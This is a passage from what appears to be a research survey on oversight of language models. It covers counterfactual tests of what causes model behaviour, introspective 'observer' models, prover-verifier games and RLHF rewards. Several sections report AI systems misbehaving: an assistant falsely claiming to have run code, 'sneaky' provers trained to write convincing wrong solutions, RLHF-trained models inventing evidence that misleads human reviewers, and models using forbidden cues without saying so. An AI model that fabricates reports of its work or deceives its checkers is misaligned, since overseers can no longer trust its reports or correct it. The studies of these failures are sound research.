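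CHIVE turns these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are still plausible, because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying. The labels depend on new responses from the target, so a mistaken theory can't make them wrong. Such a theory could make the investigator's written explanation wrong, though, and Karvonen and colleagues don't treat that explanation as ground truth.

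The method can also expose unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought included the claim that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

CHIVE works best on clear, common effects. The behaviour has to occur in at least 30% of responses. For the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't recur. Rare behaviour with complicated causes may be harder to explain and more important.

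### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read activations. The first was the natural-language autoencoder. The second, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The third, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks an activation into a short list of active features, each with a description. A predictor read a transcript and a claim, used one of the tools up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

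The table shows each predictor's AUROC on Gemma-3-27B. This is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
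| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts.

The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder's text mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the autoencoder's text, the predictor had identified the default and judged the claim correctly.

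The text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found that it explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor had to infer the cause from which things were mentioned near each other, and it could already do that by reading the transcript. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar care about what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network.

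Karvonen and colleagues add several caveats. Anyone who can run the target model could check these claims by making the edit, so the test is a proxy for harder cases where no clean edit exists. The tools were only allowed to read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment. Some edits may be unpredictable without being tried, so the best possible score is unknown. All three tools have helped investigators uncover hidden behaviour in specially trained models, where unusual training leaves concepts in the activations that are absent from the prompt.

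Anthropic uses such tools to examine its own models before release. In a shorter account of *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues say that these examinations often concern what a model believed, and involve more sophisticated behaviour than misreading a function. The tools might do better in such cases. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, which seems right given the results.

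The tools could still be useful for suggesting causes nobody had thought of. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the autoencoder paper, including the Russian answers and the rhyme, and described only the behaviour to two older versions of Opus. In every case, the cause the autoencoder had revealed was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, so an investigator might have thought of the same causes without the tool.

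### Predicting effects and naming causes

The same experiments can train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own response and one claim about an edit, and trained it to answer Yes or No. They did this with Qwen3-8B, using Opus as the investigator, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself. Self-investigation is more realistic, since the developer of a leading model won't have a much stronger model to investigate it. The Opus calls for investigating Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000.

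On new claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. This held for ordinary conversations, which resembled the training data, and for transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool, which didn't.

The more surprising success was on planted cues, which the training data did not target. The models had to say whether removing a cue would change their answer. Some cues were users' opinions about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute. Others, such as a professor's opinion, accompanied exam questions. The table shows how often each model answered Yes when the cue had changed its answer and when it hadn't. A perfect model would score 100% / 0%.

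| Target and cue | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

This is broader transfer than the planted-cue methods achieved, since CST barely carried over between cues and general counterfactuals. But only one of the four results looks reliable enough to use. Qwen3-8B still reported an influence for half of the exam cues that had none, and the larger model missed most of the real influences. However, the larger model's probabilities often ranked the cases correctly, even when it answered No to nearly all of them. The task was also somewhat easier for Opus on the exam questions, because a cue that made no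 difference was more likely to point to the correct answer.

Naming a cause nobody has suggested is more useful than predicting the effect of a given edit, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models to write the investigator's full report, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the ideas the experiments had ruled out. They then asked the models why they had given an answer, and checked whether the explanation cited the cue only when it had affected the answer. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus at 0.64. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It cited the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of the time when it hadn't.

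The larger model's gain came mostly from users' opinions, which it had never reported as an influence before training. On exam cues, the share of real influences it reported rose from 38% to 70%, but its rate of false reports also rose, from 3% to 29%. Weighting the two kinds of error equally gives an accuracy of about 0.68 before training and 0.71 after, so the model mainly became more likely to report that a cue had influenced it, whether or not it had.

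Before training, the written explanations didn't help simulators judge new claims. After training, they helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and often got the results wrong. A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of training is that a Yes-or-No label records a measured outcome, while a report teaches the model to write as if it had run experiments when it has run none.

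These labels also describe the target as it was before training, as Cheah and colleagues' labels did. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Its predictions were no more accurate than without the penalty, so changes in behaviour probably didn't limit accuracy. The penalty could still be useful, because it would let a developer add this training to a finished model with little change to how it normally answers.

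### Whether models have privileged access

A model that predicts itself well may have learned a general picture of its behaviour, which another model could learn too. The usual test for privileged access has three steps:

1. Collect data on model A's behaviour.
2. Train A and a different model, B, on exactly the same data.
3. Ask both to predict A's behaviour in new cases.

If A does better than B, it may be using something the data doesn't contain, but if B does as well as A, the data is enough to explain A's success.

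Binder and colleagues ran this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, according to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). But Karvonen and colleagues note that models had no such advantage in judging whether a hint had influenced an answer. In 2025, Song and colleagues also reported a negative result for models that had not been trained to explain themselves.

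Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with CHIVE's claims. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of examples about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This conflicts with the 25-point gap that Li and colleagues found on hints with nearly the same pair of models.

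Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in its own behaviour. Those patterns are simple when every question has a hint and four options. CHIVE's behaviours are much more varied, so both models may still have been learning the patterns when training ended. If so, the gap should appear with more data.

A difference in the questions could also explain the conflict. In Li and colleagues' test, a model can largely predict its answer without the hint by answering the question again. CHIVE's questions are about how an edit would change the rate of some behaviour over many long responses, such as whether Gemma would still misread a function after a renaming. A model can't generate those responses before answering Yes or No, so having the right weights may help much less. If so, the advantage comes from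 rerunning the computation and should shrink as rerunning gets harder.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also reports a large advantage, this time on questions about what the assistant did or would do. The researchers added a separate role, called the *observer*, to Qwen3.6-27B to answer these questions. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, and the assistant never sees its exchanges. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that no code had run.

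The observer first learned from supervised examples. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, partly on experiments from CHIVE's pipeline. It had to state the probability of some behaviour after an edit, and its expected reward was highest when it stated the measured rate, as in Self-CTRL's coin experiment.

The tests covered behaviour such as flattering the user, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The table gives the average AUROC when each system answered without reasoning first.

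| System | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

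The last two models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same data, so the researchers take the gap as evidence of privileged access. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because both models scored well below the outside model, which had no training on this assistant. Something other than lack of access probably lowered their scores, such as weaker judgement of transcripts or damage from the training. In CHIVE's test, by contrast, the second model did about as well as Opus after training.

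Reinforcement learning raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched an outside model that reasoned about the transcript. Supervised training alone produced nearly all of the 0.907 score. The researchers suspect that a single stated probability, such as 20%, carries less information than the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. They caution that they tested only one assistant, that the cheating test had only 40 cases, and that the observer may simply have learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

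The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade the observer.

A more informative comparison would use models closely related to the target. In Li and colleagues' feature experiment, Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, which suggests that having similar activations was enough for the task. If a model closely related to Qwen3.6-27B could match the observer after the same training, similarity would explain that result too. If it did clearly worse while still judging transcripts well, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

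## Rewarding solutions that a weaker verifier can check

People often care more about whether a model's answer is right than about how the model found it. An explanation can let them check the answer without solving the problem themselves. The *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write such explanations. A strong model, the prover, writes a solution, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. The verifier is the listener, but it trains partly on solutions that the prover wrote to fool it.

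### Why the verifier needs an opponent

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. Training pushes the verifier to give the correct answer and the prover to get a "yes", whatever the correct answer is:

verifier loss = −log p_verifier(correct answer | question, message)

prover loss = −log p_verifier(yes | question, message)

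The prover and the verifier both gain from a good proof when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier. The goal is a verifier with two properties from the theory of computation. It should be *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can ever convince it of a false one.

In one toy task, a verifier must determine whether an image contains a blue plus sign. It can process only part of the image, and the prover sends it a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier output "no".

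For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained another verifier with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. That verifier did not need to check anything because it could learn what the prover's messages meant, a problem Treviso and Martins also feared for their explainer and listener. Anil and colleagues then froze both verifiers and trained new provers to get a "yes" every time. The verifier from the cooperative setup accepted every false claim, while the one from the game rejected at least 99% of them, even when the researchers optimised the messages directly.

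The order in which the prover and verifier commit to a strategy also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to use any information in its messages, including signs that the answer is no, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, it needs a rule that works whatever the prover does next. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders and found that every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier only when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question.

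### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to written solutions to grade-school maths problems. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, and their main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover. They call a solution *legible* if it is clear and easy to check.

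The same prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a verifier on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers.
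2. Train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights, and repeat.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore becomes training data for the next. The verifier gives each solution a score V, and training minimises

−average of log σ(V(correct solution) − V(wrong solution)) + λ × average of V²

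where σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is small when correct solutions score well above wrong ones, and the second keeps the scores close to zero.

To reward the prover, the researchers sample a batch of solutions to the same problem and subtract the batch's average score from each one's score. Call the result V′. The reward is then:

| Role and solution | V′ above 0 | V′ of 0 or below |
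| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, correct | V′ | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −V′ | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first and third are correct. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but earns less than the second, which is wrong but more convincing.

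Penalising a correct solution more than a wrong one worked better than the more obvious reward, which was V for any solution that fitted the role and −2 for any that didn't. Under the more obvious reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which even a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can then learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find mistakes. With the reward in the table, the classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

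### What people could check

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to produce correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by hiring 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The paper's results cover 15,983 judgements and leave out four people who did no better than chance. It found that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones.

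Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check its solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, and better than those of a model trained only for correctness.

Training with the prover-verifier game also produced only about half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. This difference is called the *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when its solutions must also be easy to check.

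Some of that tax may come from the setup. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with a prover being trained to give wrong answers. The prover also had to solve the problem and present the solution in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues add that stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model for comparison, though they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

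The evidence is weaker on whether people can resist deliberate deception. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 but did all the arithmetic correctly, making the father 75. People seemed to get worse at spotting sneaky solutions in later rounds. But this was a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result is real, the game trains a model to mislead people as well as one to help them, and a developer would have to keep the sneaky version under control.

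Most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes, so the participants were weak verifiers only because they were limited to 45 seconds. The study's results may not apply to people checking a proof beyond their ability, since extra time might not help them.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its reasoning into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* only for correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work for the verifier, keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator is told the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong one.

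They call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker condition than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a translation can meet it while giving an entirely different argument from the solver's.

Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct.
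- The verifier rejects every text whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The proof assumes that the verifier commits first and that the translators then respond optimally, with any text available to them. It also assumes that the verifier could in principle classify every solution perfectly. The second assumption might be reasonable for a program that checks formal proofs, but it is optimistic for a small language model reading prose. The theorem describes the game's equilibrium under ideal play, and doesn't show that a few rounds of training get close to it.

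The experiments again used grade-school maths problems, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The system with a translator loses almost no accuracy. But the design makes this nearly certain, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time.

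The ordinary game lost about 35 points compared with the solver, which looks unusually poor given that Kirchner and colleagues' version lost about 20. Kim and Lee used different models and made several different training choices, and they stopped the ordinary game at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They acknowledge that the prover might have done better if it could reason before writing its proof. Testing this would show whether the benefit comes from using a separate translator or just from reasoning first.

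The more serious gap is that nobody measured whether people could check the translations. A legibility tax is a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking, and Kim and Lee measured only accuracy. They say the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests this can make checking harder. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator calculated 126 for today, added 42, and correctly answered 168. After eight rounds of training, it calculated the 126 and then wrote 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution had the same two steps but gave 126 as the final answer, which is wrong.

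The two solutions are almost identical apart from the final number, and the wrong one follows more directly from its steps. A reader could tell them apart only by going back to the question and doing the missing addition. This is a single example, but it shows a weakness in the training labels of both games. A solution is labelled correct if its final answer is correct, so the verifier learns to accept solutions with missing or false steps if they reach the right answer. The opponent should still make the verifier look for errors that change the answer, which puts more pressure on explanations than a reward for teaching a student does.

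### A reason to accept the answer

A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer regardless of how the prover found it. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. Their argument is sensible for a structural calculation, where a sound derivation is valuable whatever its source. It is less convincing for deciding whether to release a defendant, where there may be no answer to verify and the defendant needs to know the basis for the decision.

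With a separate translator, the gap between the solution and the process is obvious, because the system that writes the solution didn't find the answer. Suppose the solver in the temple-mound example picks B because of the professor. The translator has to keep B and argue for it. In the version of the game that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing argument, even though B is wrong.

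Their training reward partly corrects this. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses points for a score above the batch average, but a score at or below the average gets a fixed penalty of −2, which is usually worse. So the translator does best with a case for B that is only slightly more convincing than its other attempts. Neither version of the reward gives it points for mentioning the professor, and "a professor thinks so" would probably not persuade a verifier that had learned to look for sound arguments. If CST had trained the solver to admit the professor's influence in its chain of thought, the translation could easily leave that out.

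The separation does help with monitoring, because the solver's reasoning isn't trained to convince a verifier and so is under less pressure to hide the model's intentions. But Kirchner and colleagues' prover shows that reasoning can become unreadable when a model is trained only for correctness. An overseer would want to see both the translation, to check the answer, and the original reasoning, to look for signs of misbehaviour.

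### Problems without an answer key

Both games need known answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover or translator, and Kim and Lee also use them to train the solver. Kirchner and colleagues also tried using them only to train the verifier, rewarding the prover purely for the score the verifier gave it. They ended each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%, meaning that it had learned to convince the verifier with mostly wrong solutions. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier became more robust. But they found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions, though this result too comes from the flawed pilot.

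Without known answers, the verifier would need some other signal. Kirchner and colleagues suggest two options but test neither. One is to use agreement among several solutions to the same problem, which would be risky because a model can make the same mistake in all of them. The other is to train on problems with known answers and hope that the model also writes legibly on the rest.

Later work gives some idea of how far checking extends beyond arithmetic. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models that had not been trained for legibility. They showed small models the first part of a chain of thought and measured how often the small models then solved the problem, averaging over cut-off points from 2% to 100% of the chain. They call this average *transfer utility*.

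They also asked a weak monitor to judge whether full chains of thought were correct, including some in which another model had planted an error. They then compared each reasoning model's transfer utility with the monitor's precision, the share of flagged chains that were wrong. The table gives the correlations across models for the planted errors.

| Task | Correlation | After controlling for length |
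| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In maths, the monitor also caught a larger share of errors when transfer utility was higher. On the logic puzzles, it raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. In science, length explained the whole relationship. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a weak monitor can recheck a calculation from the text but can't work out a missing fact about chemistry. If so, a prover-verifier game on such questions might mostly teach the prover to write consistent, plausible-sounding arguments, because the verifier couldn't check the facts they start from. The findings are correlations among a dozen models, and the study included no human readers. It also doesn't show that training for transfer utility would make errors easier to catch.

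The study also suggests that the legibility tax isn't inevitable. Accuracy and transfer utility were weakly negatively correlated (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of twelve on transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third on accuracy and first on transfer utility. Ordinary reward models barely rewarded transfer utility when the answers were correct, so developers who want legible reasoning would probably have to reward it explicitly.

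### When the verifier is too weak

The game is meant to help people oversee models far more capable than they are, so it needs to work when the gap in capability is large. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, it worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When verifiers had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One prover answered the question about Shawna's father by repeatedly promising to define "useful concepts", and then gave his age as 385 dollars.

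A verifier as large as the prover failed as well. It didn't get more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also say that better training settings might have fixed either failure, so the range of workable verifier sizes may be wider than it appears.

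The verifier's robustness has limits even within that range. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted them for all 8,000 training steps tested, but one with a thousandth could still be fooled until round 4. All the attackers were about as capable as the prover the verifier had trained with, so a much stronger prover might find convincing errors that they missed.

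Letting the verifier ask questions might help with larger gaps between prover and verifier. In both language-model games, the prover sends one text and the verifier scores it, so a reader who doubts a step can't ask for more detail. Results in complexity theory show that a limited verifier can check much more when it can question the prover over several turns. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalises the prover-verifier game to other protocols and includes a test in which language models check code. Anil and colleagues' reason for adding an opponent still applies, because a verifier trained only with honest provers could learn to trust whatever it is told, even if it can ask questions.

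## Rewards drawn from human judgement

Kirchner and colleagues used people to test solutions, while a model supplied the reward. Human judgement can also be the source of the reward. Suppose a person reads the temple-mound question, the model's answer of B and its explanation. Any of these numbers could then serve as the reward:

- *A rating*: how good the person thinks the explanation is.
- *An imitated rating*: how good a second model predicts the person would think it is.
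- *A decision*: whether the person goes on to pick the right answer, A.

A reader might give a high rating to a fluent account of Hohokam farming that leads them to accept B, and a poor rating to an explanation that credits the professor and makes them doubt B.

Developers mostly use imitated ratings, because training needs far more scores than people can provide. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* r learns to predict their choices:

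probability of preferring e₁ to e₂ = σ(r(e₁) − r(e₂))

where σ again turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training then uses r(e) as the reward.

### Why plausible explanations get high ratings

Human ratings can't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, so they reward explanations that convince a reader who sees only the text. Raters who are short of time also take shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier findings that people approve flawed responses when they are assertive, flattering or long.

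Ratings can also fail to predict how useful an explanation is. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. In one, people's trust in explanations and preferences among them didn't predict how well people performed when using them. In the other, the design that helped people most got the lowest ratings.

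Many ratings are also unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the models' accuracy at predicting preferences, the standard test, hardly changed. A reward model can therefore pass the standard test and still guide training poorly. Random errors mostly weaken the reward, but if raters consistently prefer confident text, a model can learn to exploit that preference.

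Higher ratings do not always mean better decisions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a reader accepts or rejects each answer. A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. At first, the reader accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the explanations more confident, and both rates rise by 20 points.

| Right answers out of 100 | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Correct decisions, before | Correct decisions, after |
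| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 56 | 76 | 60 | 72 |
| 20 | 44 | 64 | 60 | 48 |

Approval rises by 20 points in every row. Decisions don't improve when half the answers are right. They improve when 80 are right, but the reader would do even better by accepting every answer, so the explanations haven't helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward based on decisions can therefore mislead too, unless the training data balances right and wrong answers.

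### The evidence that RLHF misleads people

Wen and colleagues reported a result much like this example. They used RLHF to train small models either to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, or to write programs. Hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

After training, human reviewers approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The untrained models often contradicted themselves when arguing for a wrong answer, while the trained ones argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained models' wrong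 programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote.

Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model in training was given only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could earn reward mainly by sounding right. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

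Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, and they examined the programming task only briefly.

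Wen and colleagues' experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but its faulty setup fairly represents what happens when people rate explanations for faithfulness. A reward model can't be used to check whether an answer is right without the story, just as it can't be used to check what caused an answer from the response alone. Adding more text doesn't solve the second problem, because the cause may not appear in any text.

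### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) supplied the missing information. They built two tasks in which a model can score well by using a cue without mentioning it. In one, the prompt contains a maths problem, a "math book" that includes its solution, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentions a profession, and the prompt tells it to avoid stereotypes. To find out whether the cue mattered, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

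Llama-3.1-8B used the cues despite the instructions. It was 18.1 points more accurate with the solution than without it, but the share of responses that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points. A widely used reward model made this worse by giving correct answers lower scores if they mentioned using the book, since this showed that Llama had broken the instructions. Responses that used the book without mentioning it could avoid this penalty.

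Ferreira and colleagues then had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses. In the pronoun task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and the effect of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In maths, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage from having the solution also shrank, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the maths result is less damning than it looks.

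Their remedy is to change what the reward model reads:

1. Record the model's response to the original prompt.
2. Remove the cue and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, add a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the cue.
4. Have the reward model score the response with this sentence included.

In the temple-mound example, the added sentence would say that the model had relied on the professor. It is added whether or not the response already says so, which removes most of the benefit of omitting the admission. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer matches the cue and the new one doesn't.

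The researchers used these scores for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer because of the cue without saying so, for reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters.

| Input to the reward model | Maths, 8B | Maths, 27B | Pronouns, 8B | Pronouns, 27B |
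| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Response only | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

The improvement on pronouns is substantial. In maths, even the stricter rule leaves the model only slightly better than it was before training. One limitation is that the added sentence lowers the score of honest and silent responses alike, so the reward mainly discourages using the cue. Admissions usually became more common too, but the reward doesn't directly encourage them. As with Cheah and colleagues' method, someone also has to know which part of the prompt to change. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and rewrite such parts automatically.

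### Rewards from a flow model

Even a reward model with the right information can give noisy scores. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to remove this noise in *Translate Policy to Language*. Their explainer reads about a situation an agent faced, but not what the agent decided, and writes an explanation of the decision. Three small language models then read the situation and the explanation and score every decision the agent could have made. A high score for the actual decision means the explanation made it easy to infer. These scores stand in for human judgements, so no person contributes to the reward during training.

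The agents include units in StarCraft II battles and robots doing household tasks. The method also covers multiple-choice questions, but in the paper's examples of these the "decision" is the correct answer, so the explainer learns to explain a solution, not why a particular model chose it.

A *flow model* learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data, and some image generators work this way. Here each sample is a list of scores, one for each possible decision. Write z₀ for a list of random numbers, z₁ for a list of scores from one of the language models, and t for a number between 0 and 1. Training picks a point on the straight line between the two lists,

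z_t = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀

and minimises

‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(t, z_t, situation, explanation)‖²

where v is the flow network's output. The network therefore learns which direction leads from noise to plausible scores for a given explanation. To calculate a reward, the program starts from fresh noise, follows v from t = 0 to t = 1, and takes the score of the actual decision, averaged over several starting points. The explainer also earns a reward for each sentence, equal to the change in score that the sentence produces.

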